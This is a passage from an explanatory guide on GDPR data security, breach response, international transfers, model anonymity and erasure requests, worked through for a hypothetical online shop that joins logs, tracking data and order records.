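- The vendor can place a file in one folder and do nothing else.

These permissions tend to accumulate. Someone who moves from engineering to marketing often keeps the old access, and a password created for a one-off repair stays valid for years. Every quarter, the shop should compare its accounts with the list of current staff and their jobs, and remove any access that no longer matches. The person who can read the codes should not also administer the key service.

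### Passwords in logs and copies for testing

Logs collect things that nobody meant to record. Suppose the shop's page for resetting a password puts the details in the web address:

```
198.51.100.77 [14/Oct/2026:21:58:10 +0200] "GET /reset?email=k.example@example.com&token=Qz81vTd0" 200
```

Anyone who can search the log store within the next hour could use that token to take over the customer's account. The shop also writes the visitor number into each line, which carries a similar risk because an engineer in a hurry may configure the server to record all cookies, including the one that keeps a customer logged in. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million after it stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems.

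The shop can fix this by filtering the lines on the web server before the log shipper sends them. If it removes the token from the log store instead, copies remain in the queue and the backups. The shop can check the filter by logging in once a month with an invented password and searching for that password the next day in every place on the diagram.

Copies made for testing usually have weaker protection than the original, as the Hungarian provider Digi found when an outsider got into its test database. A developer testing a new version of the nightly join needs rows with the right columns and awkward cases, such as a missing visitor number or two people using one laptop. A short program can generate 10,000 artificial rows with these features. If a fault appears only with real data, the developer should work on that data inside the warehouse, under the same access rules, in a copy that is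 deleted automatically after a week.

Backups often go unchecked until something fails. Article 32 requires the ability to restore data, and the shop can demonstrate this only by restoring a backup. Once or twice a year, it should rebuild the warehouse from a backup on an isolated machine and time the process. A restored backup also brings back the data of customers who have since withdrawn consent, so the shop needs a separate list of deletions to apply again before anyone uses the data. The list should contain only account codes and dates.

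### The Commission's security conditions for Google's search data

Article 32 doesn't spell out what "appropriate" security looks like. The Commission's July 2026 decision on Google's search data does so for one case, by setting out how the search engines that receive the data should protect it. The decision doesn't bind the shop, but it gives a regulator's detailed list of what counts as careful handling of behavioural data. PPC Land sets out the conditions, which can be applied fairly directly to the joined table.

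| Condition for search engines | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Encrypt the data in storage and in transit, with proper key management | The same, including the internal connections |
| Limit access to those who need it | Apply the roles above and review them every quarter |
| Use login with several factors that resists phishing | Passkeys or security keys for the warehouse, the log store and the coding service |
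| Make no copies or downloads to any device, including staff workstations | Let analysts query the table and export only totals |
| Log all access and attribute it to a person or system | No shared accounts |
| Keep the access logs for one year | The same, on a server that the warehouse's administrators can't alter |
| Securely erase the data after 13 months | 90 days for behavioural data, as the shop has already decided |
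| Bind staff to confidentiality and train them every year | A written undertaking and a short annual session |
| Fix vulnerabilities within the protected environment | Install security updates on a fixed schedule |

The ban on local copies is the condition that most small companies would break. When an analyst downloads the table to try something on a laptop, the access rules, the logs and the nightly deletion job no longer cover that copy. Keeping access logs for a year lets the shop check later who read which rows, and is within the six months to a year that the CNIL recommends for logs of staff activity. These logs are personal data about employees, so the shop shouldn't use them to measure how hard people work.

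Recipients must also keep the search data in a separate environment where nobody can query them together with other datasets, and subcontractors must work there too. Wolters Kluwer notes that the April draft had no such requirement, though it already banned copies on workstations. The shop can't adopt this condition in full, because the purpose of its table is to merge datasets. It can still apply the condition after the merger by keeping the finished table in an environment without access to the order database.

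Auditors report on the recipients at two levels, according to PPC Land. Before a recipient gets access, the auditor assesses whether its controls are suitably designed. Afterwards, the auditor tests every year whether the controls worked, normally over at least 12 months, although the first of these reports may cover only three months. A shop with a turnover of €15 million can reasonably decide that such audits cost too much, since Article 32 allows it to consider cost. It should still test both the design of its controls and whether they work. For example, it can check that it has a written rule removing former employees' access, then try the accounts of ten people who left last year to see whether it follows the rule.

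Some think the conditions are too weak. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law to the European Commission*, a comment on the draft, warned that a wider range of recipients meant more potential weak points. Google's own earlier contract was stricter in one respect, because it limited administrator rights to ten senior employees. More recipients would also mean more potential weak points for the shop, which is a reason to send data to fewer companies rather than write longer contracts with them.

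### Servers and vendors outside the European Economic Area

The GDPR allows a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only under the conditions in its Chapter V. In practice, companies mainly do this in two ways. If the Commission has decided that the other country protects data adequately, the company needs no further authorisation. Otherwise, the company can use safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and it must check whether that country's law allows the recipient to honour them.

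Remote access counts as a transfer, so data on a server in Frankfurt leave the European Economic Area when a support technician in India opens them. In 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's there.

Website analytics became the test case for transfers of personal data to the United States. In July 2020 the CJEU struck down the EU-US Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision then in force, because American law allowed excessive surveillance and gave Europeans no effective remedy. The privacy group noyb then filed 101 complaints about websites that used Google Analytics or Facebook's tools. In 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian authorities each found that a website's use of Google Analytics had broken the transfer rules. The sites had sent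 visitor identifiers, IP addresses and browser details to Google in the United States under standard contractual clauses. The authorities found Google's encryption inadequate because Google held the keys and American agencies could require it to hand over the data in readable form.

Those decisions are now mostly of historical interest. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It covers only American companies that have certified their compliance with its rules, and it rests partly on a 2022 presidential order that limited surveillance and led to a new Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans.

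Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent, because the executive had created it, and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 in *Latombe v Commission* (T-553/23). It found enough guarantees of the judges' independence, including limits on their dismissal, and held that EU law requires at least a review after collection, which the review court can provide.

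The General Court assessed the situation in July 2023, before the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The removals left the board, the American body that monitors parts of the arrangement, without a quorum. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend its decision. Latombe appealed to the CJEU in October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies may rely on it unless the CJEU annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. As the CJEU has already struck down two earlier arrangements, a company that depends on American vendors should have another legal way to transfer data ready.

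Under the July 2026 decision, search engines must process Google's data within the European Economic Area or ensure "essentially equivalent" protection elsewhere, according to the European Commission. Google had warned that foreign governments, especially the US government, could use intelligence laws to seize the data, PPC Land reports.

If the shop's vendor stores events in Virginia, the shop would first check the framework's public list to confirm that the vendor's certification is current and covers this kind of data. It would also name the transfer in its privacy notice. As a fallback, the contract can include standard clauses that take effect if the framework is invalidated. If the vendor isn't certified, the shop needs those clauses from the start, along with a written assessment of US law.

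A coded join key can also help with transfers. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB accepted pseudonymisation as an effective extra safeguard if the exporter alone holds the additional information and the foreign authorities couldn't identify anyone by combining the data with what they already have. Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the way the 2025 draft repeats this approach. The draft seems to leave no room for a thorough assessment of the actual risk and doesn't make clear whether companies must assume that the foreign authorities already know something about the people in the data.

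On the strict reading, the shop's present setup would fail because the vendor's script connects the visitor's browser directly to Virginia, which reveals the IP address. In 2022, the CNIL described a solution in which a server in the European Economic Area, controlled by the website, receives the events first. Before passing them on, the server removes the IP address, replaces the visitor number with a code, deletes details from web addresses and removes anything that could be used to fingerprint the visitor. The shop could use the coding service that already protects the warehouse as this server, with a separate key for the vendor. The vendor's reports would lose some detail, such as the visitor's city, and visitors would still have to consent to the script.

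## Responding to a breach

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing it without authorisation. The theft of a customer list is a breach, and so is emailing a customer spreadsheet to the wrong accountant.

Joining records makes a breach worse. A thief who steals only the shop's server logs gets IP addresses and page names, and the order database alone shows what people bought but not what they looked at. A thief who steals the joined table gets both, already matched. The same danger exists wherever data from several systems are stored together, including places that few companies think of as databases.

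### Where joined data leak

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries from several DeepSeek services, the oldest dated 6 January. It stored users' chats in readable form alongside API keys, which programs use as passwords. An outsider could also have run any command on the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz published its findings on 29 January, after DeepSeek had closed the database. The findings do not show whether anyone else had already copied the logs.

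A breach can also start at the shop's vendor. OpenAI's data was exposed through Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for software developers. Mixpanel detected a phishing campaign by text message on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker exported a dataset that included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public a day later and stopped using Mixpanel. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, whom it had notified along with the others. Several other Mixpanel customers lost data, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data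 Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*.

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU describes a breach at Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and forgot to delete the copy. On 23 September 2019, a well-meaning hacker told Digi that he could access the data of about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, offered him a reward, deleted the database and notified the Hungarian authority two days after his message.

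The authority fined Digi HUF 100 million (about €248,000). Digi called its failure to delete the data an oversight, but the CJEU held that this was irrelevant. A company may keep a test copy only as long as the tests and corrections require. The Budapest court then found that Digi had not broken the purpose limitation principle, and the authority cut the fine to HUF 80 million, as Halász explains in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The authority still faulted Digi for leaving open a flaw that had been known, and fixable, for nine years, for not testing the website's security and for not encrypting the data adequately.

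In the summer of 2026, a flaw in Metabase exposed data at many companies. Metabase draws charts from a company's databases and stores a working login to each of them. An attacker could take control of it without a password and steal those logins, as Heaton explains in *The dashboard tool with your database password* (2026). Metabase disclosed the flaw on 6 August. Three days earlier, attackers had taken the names, email addresses and login IP addresses of customers of the laptop maker Framework. Cypress, another Metabase customer, had to explain to people what Metabase was and why it had their data.

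Metabase published fixes quickly, but not everyone installed them, according to LeMagIT's *Metabase* (2026). In September, Markovic reported in *Mathspace breach exposes data on over a million students and parents* (2026) that attackers had accessed the data of Mathspace, an online maths service, through an unpatched copy of Metabase. If the shop's analysts used such a tool, it would have a login to the warehouse, where the logs, events and orders are combined.

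### What to do, in order

1. Detect the breach. Intruders moved through the systems of Miljödata, a Swedish software supplier, for three days before anyone noticed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*. The shop can set an alarm for any account that suddenly exports thousands of rows.
2. Contain it. The shop should save the logs as evidence, end the attacker's sessions, and then change passwords and keys. Mixpanel also reset every employee's password. After an attack like the one on Metabase, installing the fix is not enough, because a stolen database login works until the company changes it.
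3. Establish what the attacker took. Access logs show which account read which rows. If the logs have gaps, the shop should assume that the attacker copied everything the stolen login could reach.
4. Judge the risk to the people in the data. It depends on how easily a thief could identify them, how sensitive the data are, how many people they cover and what somebody could do with them.
5. Notify the authority. Article 33 requires this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A late notification must explain the delay.
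6. Tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Article 34 requires this without undue delay and in plain language.
7. Record the breach, including its effects and the remedy. This applies to every breach, even one the shop doesn't have to report.

The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures the company has taken. It must also give the approximate number of people and records affected and name a contact. The company can send what it knows first and add the rest later.

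The 72-hour notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the attack happens. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification (9/2022), a controller becomes aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly, but it can't delay the investigation to gain time.

### What the vendor must do

Article 33(2) requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it, but sets no 72-hour deadline. The processor should do this before judging how serious the breach is. The controller decides whether to notify the authority, and the EDPB considers the controller aware of the breach from the moment the processor reports it.

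The phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating an attack, but gave it the affected dataset more than two weeks after discovering the attack. Without the dataset, a controller can hardly tell whom to warn. The shop's contract should therefore require the vendor to send a first warning within 24 hours and a list of the affected visitor numbers as soon as it has one. Article 28 also requires the contract to say that the vendor must help the shop meet its own duties.

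### The same theft with and without the keys

Suppose an attacker steals the cookie that keeps one of the shop's analysts logged in and uses it to copy the joined table. The table has a coded row for each of the 50,000 people who agreed to have their data merged, 30,000 of whom have an account.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 November 2026, 02:14 | The attacker copies the table |
| 08:50 | An engineer sees the alarm about an export of 50,000 rows |
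| 09:10 | The shop saves the access logs, ends all warehouse sessions and blocks the account |
| 11:30 | The analyst says that she did not export anything; the shop is now aware of a breach, and the 72 hours begin |
| 15:00 | The engineers check whether the attacker also reached the coding service or the order database |
| Friday 13 November, 11:30 | The 72 hours end |

Most of what follows depends on the result of the 15:00 check. In one scenario, the logs show that the attacker reached only the warehouse. In the other, the attacker also used an administrator's stolen password to copy the token table, which links rows to account numbers, and the customer list, which links account numbers to names and addresses.

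| | Joined table only | Joined table, token table and customer list |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | Rows such as "a91f, tents, over 5 min, 2 orders" | The same rows with 30,000 names, email addresses and delivery addresses |
| Risk to people | Unlikely, if the logs are complete | High |
| Notify the authority | Not required, but advisable if the logs have gaps | By 11:30 on Friday |
| Tell the customers | No | Yes, all 30,000 |
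| Record the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Extra step | Give every row a new code, then delete the old token table | Change the stolen passwords and replace the codes |

The first column depends on each row containing little detail. If the table still had exact pages and times, the attacker could match many rows to people without the token table, and the shop would have to notify the authority. Even without those details, the shop should replace the codes, because the attacker may come back for the old token table. Once the shop has deleted every copy of that table, nobody can use it to trace the stolen rows.

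Coded rows also give less protection than encrypted ones, because the attacker can still read them. If the attacker had copied only an encrypted backup and the key was safe elsewhere, the shop would have had nothing to report as long as it still had the data. Article 34 lists encryption as a reason not to warn people, but according to the EDPB's breach guidelines, codes alone do not make data unintelligible.

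If the engineers can't finish the check by Friday, the shop should send a provisional notification. The guidelines set no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

Where the attacker has the names, the main danger is a convincing fake message. Someone who knows that a customer spent five minutes looking at tents can write to them about a problem with a tent delivery. The shop's email to customers could read:

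> On 10 November somebody broke into our systems and copied your name, email address, delivery address, number of orders and the kinds of products you looked at. They did not get your password or card details. They may use this information to write to you in our name, so please be careful with any message about an order. We never ask for passwords or card numbers by email. We have shut the intruder out and reported the theft to the data protection authority. Please send questions to privacy@example.com.

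### When a leak makes anonymous data personal

Data can be anonymous for one company only because another company keeps the identifying information secret. Suppose the shop has sold coded rows to the market research firm, and the firm can't identify anybody from them. If the shop's token table and customer list then leak online, the firm can look up whose rows it has. The rows become personal data in its hands, even though its own servers were not breached.

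Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a company that suffers a security incident should work out whether people in supposedly anonymous data are now identifiable, what its own role is, and whether it has duties under Articles 33 and 34. If a thief then took the firm's rows, the firm might have to notify a breach of data that had been outside the GDPR when it bought them. It would also need a lawful basis to keep them.

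In another example, a media company wants to share data that only its own records can link to people. It concludes that the data would be anonymous for the public authority receiving them, but not for criminals, who could intercept the data and then break into the company's poorly protected servers. It decides to improve its security and then test the data again. Whether the data the shop sells are anonymous likewise depends on how well it guards the token table. The contract should require the shop to tell the firm at once about a leak, and the firm to delete the rows. Better still, the shop could delete the link between its customers and the codes it made for the sale.

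### Compensation

The leading case on compensation under Article 82 is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21*, 2023). In July 2019, the media reported that attackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency and published data on millions of people, many of whom sued because they feared misuse. The court held that a breach does not prove poor security, but that the controller must prove its measures were adequate. Even if criminals caused the breach, the controller may have to pay compensation unless it proves that it is in no way responsible for the damage. The court also held that fear of misuse can itself be damage.

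A customer still has to show that the fear is real and well founded. In March 2026 the CJEU ruled on compensation again, in a case about an access request (CJEU, 2026, C-526/24). According to CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*, the claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but loss of control over data can count as damage even without misuse.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice is more generous to claimants, and its November 2025 ruling shows that a company can be liable for data a former processor fails to delete. A music streaming service had ended its contract with a processor in 2019. The processor announced by email that it would delete the data the next day. Instead, it moved the data to a test environment, and in 2022 hackers offered them for sale on the darknet. The court held the streaming service responsible because it had accepted the email and never obtained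 confirmation that every copy was gone. It also held that loss of control is damage in itself, and that earlier leaks of the same person's data only reduce the amount of compensation.

Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) rejects almost all of this. The law firm argues that the CJEU treats loss of control as a possible cause of damage, so a claimant must still show fear or annoyance, and that nobody can lose control of the same email address twice. The first objection fits the CJEU's wording in a 2025 case, where claimants had to demonstrate such feelings. The second is weaker for a joined table, because an address that leaked years ago doesn't reveal which tents its owner looked at last week. German lower courts don't have to follow the ruling, and another case on loss of control (C-273/25) was before the CJEU in February 2026.

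Compensation per person is small. Clyde & Co mentions €100 in connection with an earlier case about data copied from Facebook. If 1 percent of the shop's 30,000 affected customers each won that sum, the shop would pay €30,000. That equals seven and a half years of the €4,000 a year the shop gains by using the full joined table instead of past orders alone.

### Fines for poor security

Authorities fine companies for the failings behind a breach, and sometimes for not reporting one. Security fines in 2026 include EUR 1.7 million against Wind Tre (EDPB, *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*) and EUR 500,000 against Hôpital Privé de la Loire (Holzhofer, 2026, *500.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen HÔPITAL PRIVÉ DE LA LOIRE*). Holzhofer (2026) also reports a fine of EUR 1,721 against the Polish agency ARiMR in *1.721 Euro Bußgeld gegen Agencja Restrukturyzacji i Modernizacji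 Rolnictwa (ARiMR)*.

| Organisation | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wind Tre, an Italian telephone company | €1.7 million, May 2026 | Security failures affecting more than 365,000 customers |
| Hôpital Privé de la Loire, a French hospital | €500,000, September 2026 | A leak after inadequate security |
| Miljödata, a Swedish software supplier | SEK 1.8 million (roughly €165,000), October 2026 | Security shortcomings; intruders reached records on 2.2 million people |
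| ARiMR, a Polish farm agency | €1,721, November 2026 | Failure to notify a breach |

The number of people affected does not determine the fine. Wind Tre's fine was nearly €5 per customer, while Miljödata's was less than one krona per person. The Polish fine is a poor guide to what a retailer might be fined, because Article 83 lets member states limit or exclude fines on public bodies.

Miljödata could still appeal in October. The Swedish authority was still examining two municipalities and a region that had used Miljödata's software, so the shop can't assume that an authority will investigate only its vendor.

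### The proposed change

The Digital Omnibus would require companies to report fewer breaches. Under the Council's version, which Cornelißen summarises, a company would notify the authority only if the breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Each country would have one entry point that also takes reports under NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and other EU laws. The Commission had wanted one for the whole EU.

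Supporters can point out that EU authorities receive well over 100,000 reports a year, many about a letter or email sent to the wrong person, and that few lead to an investigation. The same threshold would apply to warning the authority and warning customers, so a company would assess the risk once. At a small company, the people who write the notification are often also trying to shut the attacker out, and an extra day would help them.

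The main objection is that the company would judge its own breach. Today, a company that thinks the risk is moderate must report the breach, and the authority can disagree and order it to warn people. Under the new rule, the authority might never hear of it. In the Digi case, the company had a good argument that the risk was not high, because the hacker had come forward and signed a confidentiality agreement. If it had not reported the breach, the authority would probably not have discovered the forgotten database or the nine-year-old flaw. Reports of small breaches can also reveal a pattern, for example when several companies lose data through the same dashboard tool within a week.

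The longer deadline matters less than the other change, since companies can already report in stages. The shop would still have to report the theft with names, and would still only have to record the theft of coded rows internally. The outcome would change for cases between these two, such as the theft of 300 newsletter subscribers' email addresses and nothing else. The shop would probably have to report that theft today, but not under the Council's text.

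## Handling the trained model, its predictions and users' rights

A thief could copy the purchase model as well as the joined table. The shop trained the model on 20,000 people's records, but the model's file contains only the numbers that the training software set. If those numbers are personal data, the shop needs a lawful basis to keep the file, must consider it when somebody asks for erasure, and may have to report its theft. If they are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the file, but it still applies to every score the model produces about a customer.

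### When a model is personal data

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model built to give out information about the people in its training data is never anonymous. One example is a voice generator tuned to mimic a particular person. For other models, including the shop's, authorities decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

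- somebody extracts that person's data from the model's file
- somebody obtains that person's data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

An assessment of whether a trained model is anonymous must cover all means reasonably likely to be used to identify people, including by those who get hold of the model without permission. A data protection authority may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of a public one. Passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If a company cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous, the authority may find that it breached the accountability principle.

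How much a model records about individual customers depends on its type. A logistic regression, a simple predictive model, stores roughly one number per field, such as how much each past order raises the chance of a purchase. A decision tree sorts customers into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and stores the purchase rate of each group. If a group contains only one customer, the tree has recorded what that customer did. The shop can prevent this by requiring at least 50 customers in every group.

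Some newer models for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, need the training rows, or a version of them, each time they make a prediction. A shop that used one would still be storing its joined table, so the 90-day retention period would apply to the model too.

The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation also apply the No Inference criterion to models. A model fails it if somebody can query the model with what they already know about a person and learn something specific and meaningful about them. The shop can run the Board's comparison by training the model with and without customer 51907, who agreed to the data being merged. If the customer's score barely changes, it comes from other people's behaviour. Repeating this for all 20,000 customers would be tedious, but the shop could test the 200 with the most unusual rows, whose data is most likely to have left a trace in the model.

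By contrast, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments, and the model keeps only statistical links based on how often they occur near each other. The fragments of a name mean nothing by themselves. Extracting training data usually takes a deliberate attack, which may not count as a means reasonably likely to be used because it could be too costly or even illegal. On this view, people can demand erasure from the training data and from a system's inputs and outputs, but not from the model.

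The EDPB rejected that as a general rule five months later. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) also says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

Hamburg's argument about word fragments does not apply to the shop's model, which processes rows of data rather than text. The HmbBfDI paper also cites a better comparison from the Danish authority, which likens a model to a statistical report. Such a report is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results. A logistic regression with eight numbers derived from 20,000 people is much like such a report, but a decision tree with one-person groups is not.

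### Membership inference

Membership inference is the standard test of what a model reveals about its training data. An attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker submits the person's record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained with and without that record.

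Knowing that a person's data are in a dataset can itself reveal something about them. In the EDPB's example, someone works out that Alex's data were in a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. Finding a person in the shop's purchase data reveals little more than an interest in camping, but finding them in the fraud data as a confirmed case would be far more damaging.

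In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from the predictions of TabPFN and TabICL alone if a record was in the data given to the model. They drew 4,000 random halves of a set of 1,014 clinical records on health risks in pregnancy, so each record was included 2,000 times and left out 2,000 times. For the most exposed record, the attack's accuracy approached 100 percent with both models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

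That result is a worst case for one record out of 1,014 in a small dataset. The attacker knew the whole record, including the correct answer, and could observe how thousands of versions of the model behaved. The models also use their training rows to make each prediction, which makes leaks more likely. But the GDPR protects every individual, so a low average risk would not satisfy the EDPB's test if one person were still exposed.

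Training on more data can reduce leakage, but not reliably. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that models of this kind remained vulnerable with tens of thousands of rows, although leakage fell on some of the larger datasets. Language models can also leak tables. *Tab-MIA* (2025) tested four open models trained further on tabular data. After very little of this training, some attacks ranked a record from the training data above one from outside it more than 95 percent of the time.

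In the shop's case, an outsider sees only whether a voucher arrives, not the model's confidence, and would have to imitate the customer's browsing to learn even that. Someone who steals the model file can query it without limit. The shop should therefore protect the file as carefully as the joined table, and should keep giving the marketing team a list of vouchers without scores.

### Training with differential privacy

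Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result, also works for training. The usual method changes how the software learns:

1. Pick a random batch of customers, say 500 of the 20,000.
2. Work out separately how each customer's row would change the model's numbers.
3. Clip each change to a maximum size. If a row would move two of the numbers by 3 and 4, the change has a length of 5. With a limit of 1, the software shrinks it to 0.6 and 0.8.
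4. Add up the 500 clipped changes, add random noise to the total, divide by 500 and update the model.
5. Charge the step to a privacy budget, a fixed limit on how much the whole process may reveal about any one person.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

If the noise in step 4 has a standard deviation of 2, it is typically larger than any single customer's contribution, which is at most 1. It is still small compared with a pattern that hundreds of customers share, so the model can learn the pattern without revealing who was in the batch.

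Alrawajfeh and colleagues measure the budget with a number called μ (mu), which, like ε, is smaller when privacy is stronger. Separate uses of the same data add up as squares:

μ_total² = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

Every use of the data counts toward the privacy budget, including preparation. Putting the columns on a common scale requires their averages, which depend on individual customers. In one experiment, the budget was 0.24 for this step and 0.32 for the prediction itself, which combine to 0.4. Trying several settings and keeping the best also uses up budget. A company that leaves out these steps will overstate how well it protects privacy.

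The privacy budget μ limits the probability that a membership inference attack ranks a member above a non-member to at most Φ(μ/√2), whatever the attacker knows. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| μ | Highest possible score for an attack (guessing scores 50%) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 1.6 | 87% |

If the shop trains at μ = 0.4 every three months, a customer who is in all four rounds in a year has a total μ of 0.8, and the ceiling rises from 61 to 71 percent. The guarantee also assumes one row per person. Someone who browses on a phone and a laptop without logging in has two rows, which doubles μ for them in each round.

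Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared methods of private training on 33 datasets at six privacy levels, and report that the usual methods lose substantial accuracy when privacy is strong. Suppose the strictest level, a μ of 0.05, lowered the accuracy of the shop's model by 10 points, from 80.3 percent to 70.3. The shop would then do better to drop the logs and tracking data and train an ordinary model on past orders alone, which is 74.0 percent accurate.

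The same researchers built a model called PrivTab to reduce the loss. It learns from millions of simulated tables how to predict from noisy summaries, then uses a single noisy summary of the real data. It beat privately trained logistic regression and a small neural network at strict and moderate privacy settings, though the neural network caught up at weak ones. PrivTab was most useful on smaller datasets. It fitted a dataset in about 10 milliseconds, while the other two methods took minutes. It can't yet predict quantities, such as how much a customer will spend.

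Differential privacy suits the fraud model less well. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. The shop has only 180 fraudulent orders to learn from, and clipping and noise would weaken the unusual signals in those orders.

The shop could treat the purchase model file as personal data. It already retrains the model every three months, so it can delete the old version each time and avoid proving that the model is anonymous. That proof is worth the effort for a company that wants to sell its model or keep it for years.

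### An erasure request in the shop

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure on six grounds. Four matter most to the shop: it no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, the person has objected to marketing, or the processing was unlawful. The five exceptions include legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims. The shop has one month to respond, but can take up to two more months for complex requests if it tells the person within the first month.

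For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities questioned 764 companies and other organisations during 2025. They rated overall compliance as average. Common faults included treating exceptions as automatic, unclear retention periods and a lack of written procedures. Some organisations replaced deletion with "anonymisation" that only masked a few fields. The shop would make the same mistake if it removed only the account number from a joined row, because it could still use its own logs to identify the person.

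Suppose customer 51907 writes on 16 November 2026, "Please delete everything you have about me." The shop should treat this as an erasure request, a withdrawal of consent and an objection to marketing. It has until 16 December to respond.

| Place | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Log store | Removes the visitor number, which depended on consent; keeps the rest of each line for security until its six months end |
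| Analytics vendor | Has the vendor delete the events and confirm that backups and subcontractors are covered |
| Nightly files and training machine | Deletes the customer's events and any temporary copies |
| Joined table | Deletes row a91f |
| Token table | Deletes the link between the row and the account, but only after using it to find the row |
| Derived data | Deletes the score, the product categories, the time band and the place on the voucher list; keeps weekly totals that reveal nobody |
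| Order database | Keeps invoices for as long as tax law requires, and blocks them for marketing and training |
| Backups | Leaves them intact until they expire, and adds the account code to the list of deletions to repeat after a restore |
| Purchase model | Leaves the customer out of the next training round |

The reply should say what the shop has kept, why and for how long, and tell the customer that they can complain to the authority or go to court. If the shop has passed the customer's data to others, such as a market research firm, Article 19 requires the shop to tell those recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

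Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that it is sometimes better to leave a backup unchanged, as long as the organisation repeats the deletions after restoring it, which the shop already plans to do. The EDPB has not settled how quickly data must be deleted from backups, and may issue guidance. Keeping backups for 30 days is much easier to justify than keeping them for five years.

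A request from a visitor who never logged in is harder to handle, because the shop has a visitor number but cannot tell who is writing. Under Article 11, the shop does not have to collect more data just to identify them, but the visitor can supply the number from the cookie in their browser.

People flagged by the fraud model may also ask for erasure. The shop can refuse if it needs the record for a legal claim or has compelling reasons to keep it, but it must assess each case individually. If staff later cleared the order, the shop has little justification for keeping a fraud label on the customer.

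The sanctions in the EDPB's report are small. The Finnish authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced this to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests. Malta's authority ordered a car insurer to delete the data of somebody who had only asked for a quote, much like a website visitor who fills a basket and leaves without buying. But complaints about erasure are common, making up about 19 percent of the total in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations as part of the exercise the report covers.

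### Taking a person out of a model

If the model is anonymous, there is nothing in it to erase. If it isn't, the shop has three technical options.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Delete the person's row and train again from the start | The new model has never seen the data | Expensive for large models |
| Separable shards | Train several models on separate groups of people and combine their predictions; retrain only the affected one | Complete removal at lower cost | Each model learns from fewer people |
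| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the finished model to undo the person's influence | Fast | Hard to prove that it worked |

The shop's model trains on 20,000 short rows in minutes, so retraining is the obvious choice. The shop can collect requests and retrain once a month rather than after each one. Batching requests also makes it harder to compare the old and new models and work out whose data changed.

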